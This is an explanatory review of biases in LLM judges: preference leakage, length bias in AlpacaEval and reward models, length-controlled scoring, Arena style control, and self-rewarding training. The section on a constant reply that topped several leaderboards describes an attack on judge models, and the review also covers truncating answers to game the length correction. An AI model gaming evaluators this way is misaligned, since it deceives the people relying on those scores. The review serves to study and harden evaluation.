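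A test with human votes is more informative, because people supply the gold labels and a gap can't simply be a disagreement between two judges. The researchers collected answer pairs that people had already judged and compared two error rates for GPT-4: how often it chose the answer linked to GPT-4 when people preferred the other, and how often it made the opposite mistake. The first rate was 17.8 percentage points higher. Calibrating the judge on separate comparisons reduced the gap to 7.3 points. But the paper describes the data inconsistently. The main text says that one answer in each pair came from a model that had learned from GPT-4, such as Vicuna or Alpaca. The appendix says that one came from GPT-4 itself and the other from such a model. If the appendix is right, the 17.8 points measure self-preference rather than leakage.

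### A separate test with newer models

In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) looked for preference leakage while building an AI coach for dental hygiene students. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote 4,000 practice scenarios with feedback, and the researchers fine-tuned two small models, Granite-4.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, on 1,000, 2,000 or 3,800 of them. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol then scored the models' feedback on 200 new scenarios, using seven criteria. If Sonnet 5.5 favored models trained on Sonnet 5's data, its scores should have risen relative to GPT-6.1 Sol's as the training set grew.

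The judges did not consistently favor models trained on their data. Of the 14 combinations of model and criterion, three changed significantly in the predicted direction and six in the opposite direction. On correctness, scored from 0 to 1, Claude's lead over GPT grew from 0.06 to 0.17 for the Qwen model but shrank from 0.20 to 0.15 for the Granite model. No criterion showed the predicted change in both models.

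This is not a direct replication, and several features of the design could have hidden an effect. The judge was a later version of the generator, and that relationship produced only modest leakage in the 2025 experiments. The judges scored each answer separately, whereas Li and colleagues had judges compare answers in pairs. When scoring correctness and completeness, both judges also saw Claude's original feedback as a reference, which could have led GPT to reward answers like Claude's. GPT-6.1 Sol was unusually strict on some criteria, so the researchers call it an imperfect control.

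The comparison also did not include a model trained on zero examples, and 1,000 may already be enough to pass on a style. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, could identify which model had written a student's training data after the student had seen just 32 examples. A trace that a statistical test can detect may be too weak to sway a judge, but comparing 1,000 with 3,800 examples could easily miss an effect that had already appeared by 1,000.

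### Finding out who trained on whose data

Avoiding a related judge requires knowing where a model's training data came from, which developers often don't disclose. Similar answers aren't enough to show that two models are related. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) notes that two models may agree because they share training data, have both seen the test, or have each reasoned their way to the same answer.

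Rawat and colleagues' method compares a student with an earlier version of itself. It takes answers by several possible teachers and measures how much better the student predicts each teacher's text than the earlier version did:

score for a teacher = ln(earlier version's perplexity) − ln(student's perplexity)

In an invented example, the earlier version has a perplexity of 3 on text by each of two possible teachers. The student has a perplexity of 2 on text by the first and 2.8 on text by the second. The scores are 0.41 and 0.07, so the first is the more likely teacher. The comparison with the earlier version is necessary because some text is easy for every model to predict.

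The researchers tested the method on 19 students they trained themselves, using three teachers. It picked the right teacher out of four for all 19. Perplexity alone, without the earlier version, never found the right teacher when it was Qwen3-8B or GPT-OSS-120B. The full method also picked the right teacher out of ten for seven public models trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1.

It is harder to tell whether a model had any of the suspected teachers at all. In the controlled tests, the method was correct in 83% of cases when the researchers set its threshold using other students of the same teachers, and in 61% when the teacher was new. It detected only one of seven students of Llama 3.3 70B, whose influence was faint. For the models trained on DeepSeek-R1, accuracy fell to zero when the researchers used only the teacher's final answers, without its reasoning. This is a serious limitation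 because many commercial models hide their full reasoning. The method also requires the student's token probabilities, which outsiders can get for open models but often not for commercial ones.

The method ranked DeepSeek-R1 as the most likely teacher of Alibaba's QwQ-32B, whose training data is not public. The release dates fit, since R1 came out between QwQ's preview and final versions. Rawat and colleagues call this result preliminary because the candidate teachers may have learned from one another.

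Such links can affect research on bias as well as leaderboards. Chen, Wang and colleagues chose their gold judges to avoid preference leakage, but one of the three was DeepSeek-V3. In a further experiment, they measured self-preference in a Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's output. It gave itself a win rate of 53.8%, and the gold judges gave it 49.0%. If DeepSeek-V3 overrated a model trained on a related model's output, the 49.0% is too high, and the Qwen model's self-preference is larger than the 4.8 points they reported.

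## Why did AlpacaEval reward long answers?

AlpacaEval began as a cheap way for researchers to check their own experiments. Its makers did not correct for length because people seemed to like long answers about as much as the judge did. Once AlpacaEval became a public leaderboard, developers could raise a model's score by making its answers longer.

### From research tool to leaderboard

In *AlpacaFarm* (2023), Dubois, Li and colleagues built a simulator for research on training from feedback that uses language models in place of human raters. They trained versions of LLaMA 7B by several methods, and 13 simulated raters compared these models' answers with those of text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. AlpacaEval uses nearly the same test instructions.

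Training made the answers longer. They averaged 278 characters after supervised fine-tuning, 570 when a reward model picked the best of 16 attempts, and 637 after reinforcement learning. (The paper gives the last figure in tokens, but no answer could exceed 300 tokens, so it is almost certainly in characters.) To keep lengths comparable, the researchers told ChatGPT and GPT-4 to stay under 1,000 characters. People then gave the best LLaMA 7B model a win rate of 55.1% and ChatGPT 52.9%, which the researchers attributed mainly to the limit on ChatGPT. In AlpacaEval, which had no such limit, ChatGPT scored 89% and the LLaMA model 44%. AlpacaEval also used a different judge, so length may not explain the whole change.

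AlpacaEval replaced the 13 raters with a single GPT-4 judge and raised the maximum answer length from 300 to 2,000 tokens. Anyone could submit a model, and outside developers added more than 100. According to the project's PyPI documentation (*alpaca eval*), the maintainers had time to verify only models in the top five.

AlpacaEval's makers knew that its GPT-4 judge favored long answers. They had collected four human votes on each of about 650 pairs of answers. In pairs whose lengths differed by more than 30 characters, the judge preferred the longer answer 68% of the time, and people did 64% of the time. The makers had already reworded the judge's prompt to weaken this preference, and they left what remained because it was so similar to people's.

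Ecosyste.ms' *alpaca_eval*, a copy of the documentation, reports that a rule of always picking the longer answer matched the majority of human voters in 62.2% of cases. A single person matched the majority in 65.7%, and the GPT-4 judge did in 69.2%. But the rule ranked whole models poorly, with a correlation of 0.27 with the human ranking of nine models, compared with 0.97 for GPT-4. Nine models are too few to estimate these correlations precisely, but a gap this large suggests that GPT-4 was responding to much more than length.

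The human votes were a weak reason to leave length uncorrected. AlpacaEval's makers suspected that their paid raters favored style over factual accuracy, and Tatsu Lab warned on the leaderboard page that longer answers might not be more useful. The votes also came from AlpacaFarm, which limited answers to 300 tokens, so they could not show how people would react to the much longer answers that AlpacaEval allowed.

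By March 2024, some of the highest raw win rates belonged to models with very long answers. A fine-tuned Mistral model, whose submitted answers were the best of 16 attempts, averaged 2,616 characters and had a win rate of 34.9%. Claude 3 Opus averaged 1,388 characters and had a win rate of 29.0%. Preference training often lengthens answers, so this doesn't show that the Mistral model's developers were trying to exploit the judge.

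### Asking for short and long answers

In their 2024 paper, Dubois and colleagues tested how easily length could change a score. They had each model answer the AlpacaEval instructions three times, once with no extra instruction, once with an instruction to be as concise as possible while giving all the necessary information, and once with an instruction to give as much detail as possible. The judge and the baseline stayed the same. The table gives the raw win rates.

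| Model | Concise | Standard | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (the baseline) | 22.9% | 50.0% | 64.3% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7% | 18.3% | 24.6% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4% | 15.8% | 23.2% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% | 15.7% | 24.4% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4% | 9.2% | 12.8% |
| Alpaca 7B | 2.0% | 2.6% | 2.9% |

Adding one sentence to the prompt about how much detail to give moved GPT-4 Turbo's score by as much as 41 points. Such a request could also change the ranking. Claude 2.1 and the June 2023 version of GPT-4 scored about the same under standard conditions, but Claude scored 24.4% if its developer asked for detail and GPT-4's did not. Weak models gained few points, and Alpaca 7B stayed far behind the others however much detail it was asked for.

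The test shows, as intended, that the score is easy to manipulate. It can't show how much of the 41 points is bias, because a request for detail changes an answer's content as well as its length, and a request for brevity can make a model leave out something useful. The study also collected no human votes on these answers. Dubois and colleagues' length-controlled win rate, introduced in the same paper, greatly narrowed the range.

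### Length in training from human feedback

Singhal, Xu and colleagues had already found a similar preference in reward models in *A Long Way to Go* (2023). They trained Llama 7B models with reinforcement learning on three collections of preferences: human ratings of answers to general questions (WebGPT), votes on technical answers from Stack Exchange, and automatically generated labels (RLCD). They then sorted answers from before and after training into groups of similar length and measured how much the reward rose within each group. The rest of the gain in reward came from a shift toward longer answers.

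They also trained models with a reward that ignored content:

reward = 1 − |length / target length − 1|

An answer of 90 tokens scores 0.75 when the target is 120 tokens, regardless of its content. The win rates below are against the model before reinforcement learning, as judged by AlpacaFarm's simulated raters.

| Data | Average length before and after normal training | Share of reward gain left at equal length | Win rate, normal reward | Win rate, length-only reward |
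|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 to 230 tokens | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack Exchange | 203 to 257 tokens | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | 59 to 94 tokens | 27% | 63% | 64% |

The length-only reward did about as well as a reward model trained on thousands of preferences, but the WebGPT results indicate that the judges responded to more than length. The model trained on length alone won 56% of its comparisons there, even though its answers averaged 118 tokens, about half as long as the normally trained model's. The longest of eight answers from the original model averaged 141 tokens but won only 48%, so training for length had also changed the content. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the usual penalty for drifting from the original model kept the answers from becoming repetitive, so the model had to add description to reach the target length.

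The human and automatic labels marked the longer answer as better in 56% to 63% of pairs, which is only a mild preference. The reward models exaggerated it, with correlations of 0.55 to 0.72 between length and reward. Singhal and colleagues found that the longer answer had won in most of the examples the models learned most confidently, and that many of the other examples were hard to learn at all. Balancing the Stack Exchange data by length removed the correlation but made the reward model less accurate. Even so, the chat model trained with it wrote shorter answers (148 tokens) that beat the normally trained model's in 57% of comparisons.

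### Early tests of judges

In *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models*, Saito, Wataoka and colleagues (2023) looked for the same preference in GPT-4 as a judge. They had one small model write 100 answers to each of three creative prompts, such as a blog post about a trip to Hawaii. GPT-4 compared pairs of these answers in both orders, and when one was much longer, it almost always chose the longer one. The researchers noted that the longer answers may have been better.

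They therefore turned to conversations for which people had already chosen the more helpful reply, and defined the bias as a difference between two error rates:

length bias = error rate when people chose the shorter answer − error rate when people chose the longer answer

A judge has a length bias of 0.33 if it disagrees with people on 50% of the pairs where they chose the shorter answer and on 17% of the others. GPT-4 scored 0.328 and GPT-3.5 0.428. Both often picked the longer answer when people had picked the shorter one.

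A perfect judge can appear biased on this measure if the human votes contain mistakes. Suppose the longer answer is better in 70 of 100 pairs, and people choose wrongly 20% of the time whichever answer is better. The shorter answer then gets 38 votes, 14 of them mistaken, and the longer answer gets 62, 6 of them mistaken. A judge that is always right would disagree with 37% of the votes for shorter answers and 10% of the votes for longer ones, for a measured bias of 0.27. People did favor longer replies in this dataset, so part of GPT-4's 0.328 may come from errors in the votes.

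Saito and colleagues also noted that length differs from the traits that usually matter in studies of fairness. A fair hiring test should ignore an applicant's race, but a fair judge should sometimes consider an answer's length, because an answer can be too short to help or too long to read.

### When is a longer answer better?

The prompt for the note to the neighbor asked for two sentences, so the five-sentence answer broke an instruction. If the prompt had set no limit, adding the name of a dog trainer might have made the longer note more useful, but adding three sentences that repeated the complaint would not have.

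Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, argue that judges mostly reward the extra information in long answers. They split the quality a judge sees in an answer into two parts:

perceived quality ∝ desirability + information mass

Desirability covers qualities that don't depend on length, such as being correct, consistent and polite. Information mass is how much information the answer contains, which usually grows with length. The researchers measure it with conditional entropy, a statistic that is higher for more varied text. Naming the dog trainer would raise the note's information mass, while adding an insult would lower its desirability.

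They tested each part separately, with GPT-4 Turbo as the writer, the baseline and the judge. In the first test, they kept information mass roughly constant and asked for answers that were biased, illogical, contradictory, offensive or full of unrelated details. All had win rates well below 50%. So did ordinary answers pasted three times, which added length but no new information. In the second test, they asked only for concise or detailed answers. The concise answers had a win rate of 16.0% and the detailed ones 65.8%.

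The pasted answers are good evidence that GPT-4 Turbo did not reward length alone, but word-for-word repetition is easier to notice than most real padding. The second test can't separate the effect of information from the effect of length, because both rose together. Conditional entropy also doesn't measure relevance. For example, adding a paragraph on the history of dog breeding to the note to the neighbor would raise the note's information mass but make the note worse.

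Hu and colleagues also had GPT-4 Turbo answer every instruction at five set lengths. The judge compared these answers with the model's ordinary ones, which averaged 364 words.

| Requested length | Average words | Information mass | Raw win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 200 words | 146 | 364 | 20.7% |
| 200 to 400 | 355 | 414 | 47.3% |
| 400 to 600 | 541 | 435 | 62.6% |
| 600 to 800 | 708 | 447 | 71.2% |
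| 800 to 1,000 | 913 | 456 | 67.0% |

The win rate peaked at around 700 words and then fell, although information mass kept rising. The researchers attribute the fall to a loss of desirability, for example because very long answers become less consistent. That is plausible, but they did not measure desirability separately here, and the formula could fit almost any result this way. The peak rules out a judge that always prefers more words, but 700 words also seems high for instructions that are mostly simple.

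Their human votes are more informative. Twenty-five people who work in technology and know language models well compared the concise and detailed answers with the baseline's. They gave the concise answers a win rate of 10.8% and the detailed ones 61.6%, a difference of 51 points. When GPT-4 Turbo was the judge, the difference was 50 points. For Llama 3 70B's answers, the difference was 40 points for both people and the judge, and for Qwen1.5 72B's it was 36 points for people and 30 for the judge. By this measure, the judge did not favor detailed answers more than people did.

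Other results support the view that judges reward padding. In one of Hu and colleagues' own examples, which asked whether a tweet was offensive, GPT-4 chose an answer of more than 500 words, while people chose a much shorter one. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compared pairs of answers that researchers had altered in a single feature, and found that reward models' length preferences differed substantially from people's. Averages over ordinary answers can hide such cases, because most detailed answers to real questions contain something useful.

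The two views are compatible if a judge rewards real detail and sometimes mistakes padding for it. Testing this requires separate pairs of answers for each case. *Judging the Judges* (2026) cut some answers short, so that the longer version was more complete, and padded others with filler. Each of its five judges chose the complete answer in at least 88% of cases, but they differed in how they treated filler.

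Agreement with people does not settle whether longer answers deserve higher scores either, because people may also be swayed by length. When LMSYS, the organization behind Chatbot Arena, adjusted its human votes for length and formatting, the ranking of models changed (*Does style matter?*, 2024). A better test would measure whether longer answers helped people finish a task or remember the facts, which none of these studies did.

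A prompt that produces longer answers can distort a leaderboard even if those answers are better. Hu and colleagues wrote a short prompt that asked for detailed, relevant and logical answers. It raised GPT-4 Turbo's win rate from 50.0% to 70.2% and Llama 3 70B's from 34.3% to 56.5%. People gave the new GPT-4 Turbo answers a 66.7% win rate, so the prompt may well have helped users. But it also moved Llama from well behind the baseline to ahead of it without any change to the model. Dubois and colleagues argue that readers take a leaderboard to be ranking models, so the choice of prompt should have little effect on the scores.

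## How does length-controlled scoring work, and what does it miss?

To calculate a length-controlled win rate, Dubois and colleagues take the judge's existing verdicts, fit an equation that predicts them partly from length, and then calculate what the equation would predict if the two answers were equally long. This doesn't require shortening or rewriting any answers. AlpacaEval switched to this score on 12 March 2024, according to its documentation.

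### The regression

The equation is a logistic regression. It adds up three terms and turns the total into a probability with the function σ:

probability that the judge prefers model m = σ(model term + length term + instruction term)

- model term = θ_m − θ_b
- length term = φ × tanh(d / s)
- instruction term = (ψ_m − ψ_b) × γ_x

The model term is the difference in general strength between model m and baseline b. In the length term, d is the length of the model's answer minus the length of the baseline's, s is the standard deviation of that difference, and φ measures how strongly the verdicts depend on length. In the instruction term, γ_x is how hard prompt x is for the baseline, and the ψ values measure how much each model's results depend on that difficulty. For example, the baseline may be better at code than at poetry. Allowing for such differences makes the estimate of the length effect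 more precise.

The function tanh turns any number into one between −1 and 1. A length difference of 0.5 standard deviations becomes 0.46, a difference of 1 becomes 0.76, 2 becomes 0.96 and 3 becomes 0.995. An extra paragraph therefore changes the result a lot when the answers are close in length, but very little when one is already much longer. Dubois and colleagues chose tanh because they expected extra length to have strongly diminishing returns.

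To get the length-controlled win rate, they leave out the length term:

length-controlled win rate = 100 × average over prompts of σ(model term + instruction term)

In an invented example, the model term is 0.2 and the instruction term is zero. The model's answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, and φ is 0.6, so the length term is 0.6 × 0.76 = 0.46. The predicted probability that the judge prefers the model's answer is σ(0.66), or 66%. Removing the length term corrects for length and lowers the probability to σ(0.2), or 55%. If the answer were one standard deviation shorter than the baseline's instead, the probability would be 44% before the correction and still 55% after it.

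The corrected figure still behaves like a win rate. Swapping the model and the baseline reverses the sign of every term, because tanh(−t) = −tanh(t). Since σ(−t) = 1 − σ(t), the 66% becomes 34% and the 55% becomes 45%, so the two sides add up to 100%. For a model compared with itself, all three terms are zero and the result is 50%. The fitted values can also predict the result for two models the judge never compared, and Dubois and colleagues used them to predict the whole leaderboard with other models as the baseline.

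### Fitting the equation

In early 2024 the leaderboard had more than 120 models and 805 prompts, which gave about 100,000 verdicts. Dubois and colleagues first fitted all the models together to estimate each prompt's difficulty. They then fixed those difficulties and fitted the other values separately for each model, so that adding a new model would not change existing scores.

The regression is fitted separately for each model, so φ is estimated only from that model's answers. The regression compares prompts where the model wrote much more than the baseline with prompts where it wrote only a little more, or less. If a model exceeded the baseline's length by a similar margin on every prompt, its length term would be nearly constant, and the regression could hardly separate the effect of length from the effect of greater strength.

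A developer could also exploit the correction by cutting poor answers short. Suppose a model gives a few excellent answers of about the baseline's length and many poor ones, and the developer cuts the poor ones down to a few characters. Nearly all the losses then come from very short answers, so a simple regression attributes them to length and predicts a high win rate at equal length. When Dubois and colleagues did this to a set of GPT-4 answers, the raw win rate was 3.7% but the length-controlled one was 25.9%. They added a mild penalty on large values of φ, so that the regression attributes results to the model's strength first and to length only afterwards. The penalty had almost no effect on ordinary models and reduced the 25.9% to 12.2%, which is still more than three times the raw win rate.

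### Does it remove the advantage of long answers?

The table shows results from a repeat of the test in which models received the AlpacaEval prompts with a request for brevity, no extra request, or a request for detail. The first three columns of figures are length-controlled win rates. The last two give the gap between each model's highest and lowest score, in percentage points.

| Model | Concise | Standard | Detailed | Gap, controlled | Gap, raw |
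|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (the baseline) | 41.9% | 50.0% | 51.6% | 9.7 | 41.4 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 23.0% | 23.7% | 23.2% | 0.7 | 10.9 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 21.6% | 30.2% | 33.8% | 12.2 | 13.8 |
| Claude 2.1 | 18.2% | 25.3% | 30.3% | 12.1 | 15.2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 15.8% | 19.3% | 22.0% | 6.2 | 5.4 |
| Alpaca 7B | 4.5% | 5.9% | 6.8% | 2.3 | 0.9 |

The correction worked very well for GPT-4 Turbo and Mixtral. Asking GPT-4 Turbo for detail raised its raw win rate by 14.3 points but its controlled one by only 1.6. The gap between prompts barely shrank for the June 2023 version of GPT-4 and for Claude 2.1, and it grew for the two weakest models. This is partly because the correction raised these models' scores, and a score near 25% has more room to move than one near 10%. Asking the older GPT-4 for detail instead of brevity multiplied its odds of winning by 2.9 before the correction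 and by 1.9 after it. Dubois and colleagues report that the typical variation relative to a model's average score fell from 25% to 10%. That is a real improvement, but a developer could still gain by asking for detail. Claude 2.1 scored 30.3% when asked for detail, level with the older GPT-4's 30.2% under the standard prompt.

Some of the remaining gap is probably legitimate, because the requests also changed the content of the answers and the correction adjusts only for the number of characters.

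Length control raised the scores of most of the leading models on the March 2024 leaderboard, because the baseline's answers were longer than theirs. Claude 3 Opus rose by 11.4 points to 40.4%, and the June 2023 GPT-4 rose by 14.4 points and 20 places. The models whose scores fell were mostly open models that had gone through preference training. The fine-tuned Mistral model with the very long answers fell by 4.9 points to 30.0%, which took it from 5.9 points ahead of Claude 3 Opus to 10.4 points behind. Dubois and colleagues consider this consistent with open models having exploited the judge's preference for length, perhaps unintentionally.

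### Agreement with human votes

Length control raised the rank correlation between AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models. A bootstrap test, which repeats the calculation on random resamples of the data, gave a p-value of 0.07, so the improvement narrowly missed the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. The already high correlation of 0.94 left little room for a clearer result.

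Correlations of this kind depend heavily on which models they cover. A ranking that runs from Alpaca 7B to GPT-4 Turbo is easy to get mostly right. LMSYS (2024) compared 20 leading models and found a correlation of 0.908 for length-controlled AlpacaEval, against 0.913 for MT-Bench and 0.941 for Arena-Hard-Auto. LMSYS had an interest in the result because it makes Arena-Hard-Auto, but the correlation should be lower anyway for models that are close in quality.

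The rise from 0.94 to 0.98 suggests that length affected the raw score more than it affected voters' choices. But voters may be swayed by length too, so the rise doesn't show that the corrected score measures quality alone.

### Simpler corrections

Users of AlpacaEval had proposed two simpler methods. A length-balanced win rate is the average of two win rates, one for prompts where the model's answer is longer than the baseline's and one for prompts where it is shorter. If a model wins 60% of the first group and 40% of the second, its score is 50%, regardless of how many prompts are in each group. A length-normalized win rate is the raw win rate divided by a number that grows with the average difference in length.

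| Method | Points gained by cutting poor answers short | Variation across the three requests | Correlation with Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (raw win rate) | 0.0 | 26% | 0.94 |
| Balancing | 40.8 | 15% | 0.95 |
| Normalizing | 3.6 | 15% | 0.96 |
| Regression (length-controlled) | 8.5 | 10% | 0.98 |

Balancing fails badly when one group is small. If a model writes more than the baseline on 95% of prompts, about 40 answers determine half of its score. A developer can also easily exploit the method by truncating poor answers so that the longer group contains only a handful of good ones.

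Normalizing did better than the regression against that attack and was not far behind on the other two measures. The main drawback of normalizing is that the two models' scores no longer add up to 100%, as proper win rates would. Suppose a model beats an opponent that writes shorter answers 80% of the time, and the method divides the model's score by 1.2 and the opponent's by 0.8. The new scores are 67% and 25%. Dubois and colleagues preferred the regression partly for this reason, and partly because it estimates a clearly defined quantity.

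### When good content needs more words

Statisticians call that quantity a controlled direct effect. In this account, a model affects the verdict directly through the quality of its answers and indirectly through their length, and the regression removes the indirect part. Removing it is right only if length has no merit of its own. If the longer note to the neighbor wins because it names a dog trainer, the name is part of the answer's quality, but it also adds words. The regression has no information about what the words mean, so it treats the trainer's name and a repeated complaint alike.

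The estimate of φ can also be distorted when length is related to correctness. Suppose a model writes out its reasoning on hard questions, which makes those answers both longer and more often correct. The judge rightly prefers them, but the regression associates the wins with length, so the correction takes away credit for being correct. Conversely, if a model rambles when it doesn't know the answer, its longest answers will tend to lose, and φ will be too low to correct for padding elsewhere. Dubois and colleagues list wanting to compare answers at equal length as a simplifying assumption of the method.

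Hu and colleagues compared the corrected scores with human votes, using answers GPT-4 Turbo wrote when asked to be brief, to be detailed, or to be detailed but also relevant and logical. They also built an alternative correction, AdapAlpaca, which replaces the fixed baseline answers with reference answers that GPT-4 Turbo wrote at five set lengths. The judge compares each answer with the reference from the same 200-word band.

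| Request | People, usual baseline | Judge, raw | Judge, length-controlled | People, matched length | Judge, matched length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brevity | 10.8% | 16.0% | 35.2% | 29.6% | 28.4% |
| Detail | 61.6% | 65.8% | 54.1% | 56.0% | 55.4% |
| Relevant, logical detail | 66.7% | 70.2% | 49.4% | 58.9% | 57.8% |

Hu and colleagues conclude that the method is unreliable because the length-controlled scores differ from the first column by up to 24 points. This comparison is unfair because the first column records people's choices between answers of very different lengths, while the length-controlled score estimates the result for answers of equal length. The fourth column is a better comparison because it records people's choices when the lengths were similar. Against that column, the length-controlled score is 5.6 points too high for the brief answers, 1.9 too low for the detailed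 ones, and 9.5 too low for the relevant, logical ones.

The last gap is the most serious evidence against the correction. People preferred those answers to the usual baseline and to references of similar length, but the length-controlled score put them slightly below GPT-4 Turbo's ordinary answers. Here the regression seems to have removed credit for quality as well as for length. The evidence covers only one model and three requests, and GPT-4 Turbo may write worse when it has to meet a word count, which would make the matched references easier to beat.

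Matching answers by length also has drawbacks. Models that write at different lengths are scored against different reference answers, and the length bands are wide enough that a 390-word answer can be compared with a 210-word one. Someone also has to generate new references whenever the baseline changes. The advantage is that the judge compares two real answers of similar length, so nobody has to predict its verdict on an answer the model never wrote.

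Hu and colleagues used both versions of the benchmark to measure the effect of DPO on three models from TÜLU 2, a family of open chat models. DPO lengthened the 7-billion-parameter model's answers from an average of 204 words to 283. It raised the model's win rate by 4.7 points on AlpacaEval and by 3.2 points with matched references. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the gains were 8.3 and 7.0 points. Most of the improvement remained with matched references, but AlpacaEval overstated it by between a fifth and a half.

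### What stays in the model term

The regression puts any consistent advantage that does not vary with length into the model term, whether it comes from quality or bias. If the judge adds a small bonus to all of a model's answers because their wording is familiar, θ_m rises by the same amount, and the length-controlled win rate still includes it. This applies to both self-preference and preference leakage. The maintainers acknowledge in AlpacaEval's documentation that the correction covers only length, not judges' preference for text similar to their own, which they thought was a smaller problem.

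Dubois and colleagues suggest handling other biases by adding more terms to the regression. That can work for a bias toward lists, because a model uses lists in some answers and not in others, so the regression can compare the two. It can't work for self-preference when there is only one judge. A term for "the judge wrote this answer" would be 1 for all of one model's answers and 0 for all other answers, so the regression couldn't separate self-preference from that model's strength. Estimating self-preference requires a second judge or human labels.

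### Style control

In August 2024, LMSYS applied the same idea to Chatbot Arena's human votes and added formatting. The site's ratings already came from a logistic regression, known as a Bradley–Terry model, in which each model has a strength β. Style control adds a term for each feature of style:

probability that A beats B = σ(β_A − β_B + γ₁ × length + γ₂ × lists + γ₃ × headers + γ₄ × bold)

Each feature is a relative difference, (A − B) / (A + B), which LMSYS normalizes so that the coefficients are comparable. Two pairs of answers can both differ by 20 tokens, but 520 tokens against 500 gives a length difference of 0.02 before normalizing, while 40 against 20 gives 0.33. AlpacaEval's tanh would treat the two pairs alike because it starts from the absolute difference. Style control also uses one length coefficient for all models, whereas AlpacaEval fits a separate one for each. The correction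 therefore still applies to a model that is always long-winded, but it relies on voters responding to length in the same way whichever model wrote the answer.

Length had by far the largest effect on votes.

| Features in the regression | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

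For two equally strong models, one unit of the length feature raises the chance of winning from 50% to 56%, and one unit of the list feature raises it to 51%. The list coefficient is more than three times as large when the regression leaves out length, so much of the apparent preference for lists was a preference for the longer answers that contain them.

Formatting still affected some models' ranks more than length did. Claude 3 Opus ranked 16th without controls, 14th with length control alone, 8th with formatting control alone and 10th with both. GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 8th with length control and to 11th with both, and Grok-2-mini fell from 6th to 18th. Controlling only for length would have missed much of the change for Opus and GPT-4o-mini.

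Arena-Hard-Auto offers the same adjustment, but with the judge's verdicts in place of human votes. The coefficients then measure the judge's style preferences, which may differ from people's.

The main weakness, as LMSYS acknowledged, is that the analysis is observational. It can't show whether voters liked an answer for its length or for something useful that made it longer, such as a written-out chain of reasoning. LMSYS said it hoped to run randomized trials to separate the two. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* later extended the regression to emoji and to how positive or negative an answer sounds. LMArena gave the same warning about that version, since a positive tone may simply accompany better answers.

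The effects of style also vary by task. In August 2025, Arena made ordinary ratings the default again for its search leaderboard because style affected votes there differently than in ordinary chat, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*.

In May 2026 the site added two terms for biases unrelated to style. It had begun turning some one-model chats into contests by having two randomly chosen models continue the conversation. Voters favored the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier replies. The second bias resembles family preference, but with people as the judges. A regression can estimate it because the same model sometimes continues a conversation begun by its own company's model and sometimes one begun by a rival's. AlpacaEval has no such variation because it uses a single judge.

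### A constant reply that topped the leaderboard

All these corrections assume that the judge is at least evaluating the answers. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng and colleagues (a different team from the one behind MT-Bench) tested what happens when it isn't by submitting one fixed text as the reply to all 805 AlpacaEval prompts. The text was unrelated to every question, and they had prepared it without using the benchmark's prompts. A human judge would presumably never have preferred it.

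| Entry, as of October 2024 | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Constant reply | 86.5% | 76.9% |
| Best entry from the community | 78.5% | 77.6% |
| Best model verified by the maintainers | 57.5% | 51.3% |

On raw win rate, the constant reply was just behind the best community entry, but length control put it 8 points ahead. Because the reply was short, the regression estimated that it would have won even more often at the baseline's length. The correction could not detect that the reply did not answer the prompts.

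Replies containing self-praise or an instruction to pick them had win rates below 1%. The successful text was a deliberate attack on how the judge processes its instructions, and ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything like it by accident. The result therefore doesn't mean that the other scores on the leaderboard are fraudulent, but it does mean that a high score is weak evidence when nobody has read the answers.

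Constant replies also outscored the best models on two other benchmarks with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. They scored 83.0% on Arena-Hard-Auto, where the best model had 82.6%, and 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench, where the best had 8.96. Replies adapted to two Llama 3 judges reached length-controlled win rates of about 95% on AlpacaEval. Keeping the judge's exact instructions secret and publishing only paraphrases did not stop an attack on a Llama 3 judge, and a filter for unusually unpredictable text did not reliably catch the replies used against GPT-4 Turbo.

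AlpacaEval's maintainers kept the constant reply on the leaderboard and labeled it adversarial. Klu reports that the reply still has the highest score in the official table and that GPT-4.1 became available as a judge in August 2025. OpenTrain found on 2 August 2026 that the project had last been updated 358 days earlier. The documentation advises against using AlpacaEval for important decisions, such as whether to release a model. In September 2025, Arena, which has to guard against dishonest voters instead of deceptive answers, began discarding votes from users with statistically abnormal voting patterns.

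## What happens when a model is trained on its own judgments?

Length control corrects scores after judging. If the judge also picks the training data, the model learns the judge's preferences, and correcting the scores can't undo that. In self-rewarding training, the model being trained is also the judge, so each round can change both how it writes and how it judges.

### The self-rewarding loop

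Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, started from Llama 2 70B. They fine-tuned it on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of how to grade an answer, which gave them a first model, M1. They then ran this loop twice:

1. A separate model writes new prompts, and the current model writes four answers to each.
2. The current model grades each answer out of 5. It does this three times, and the researchers average the grades.
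3. The researchers pair the answer with the highest grade with the one with the lowest, and drop the prompt if the grades are equal.
4. They train the model on these pairs with DPO, which produces the next model.

M1 graded the 3,964 pairs that trained M2, and M2 graded the 6,942 pairs that trained M3. The grading instructions reserve the fifth point for answers without extraneous information, so in principle a padded answer should lose a point. The model became a slightly better judge, with its agreement with human rankings of answer pairs rising from 78.7% for M1 to 81.7% for M3.

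| Model | AlpacaEval 2 win rate | Average answer length |
|---|---|---|
| M1 | 9.94% | 1,092 characters |
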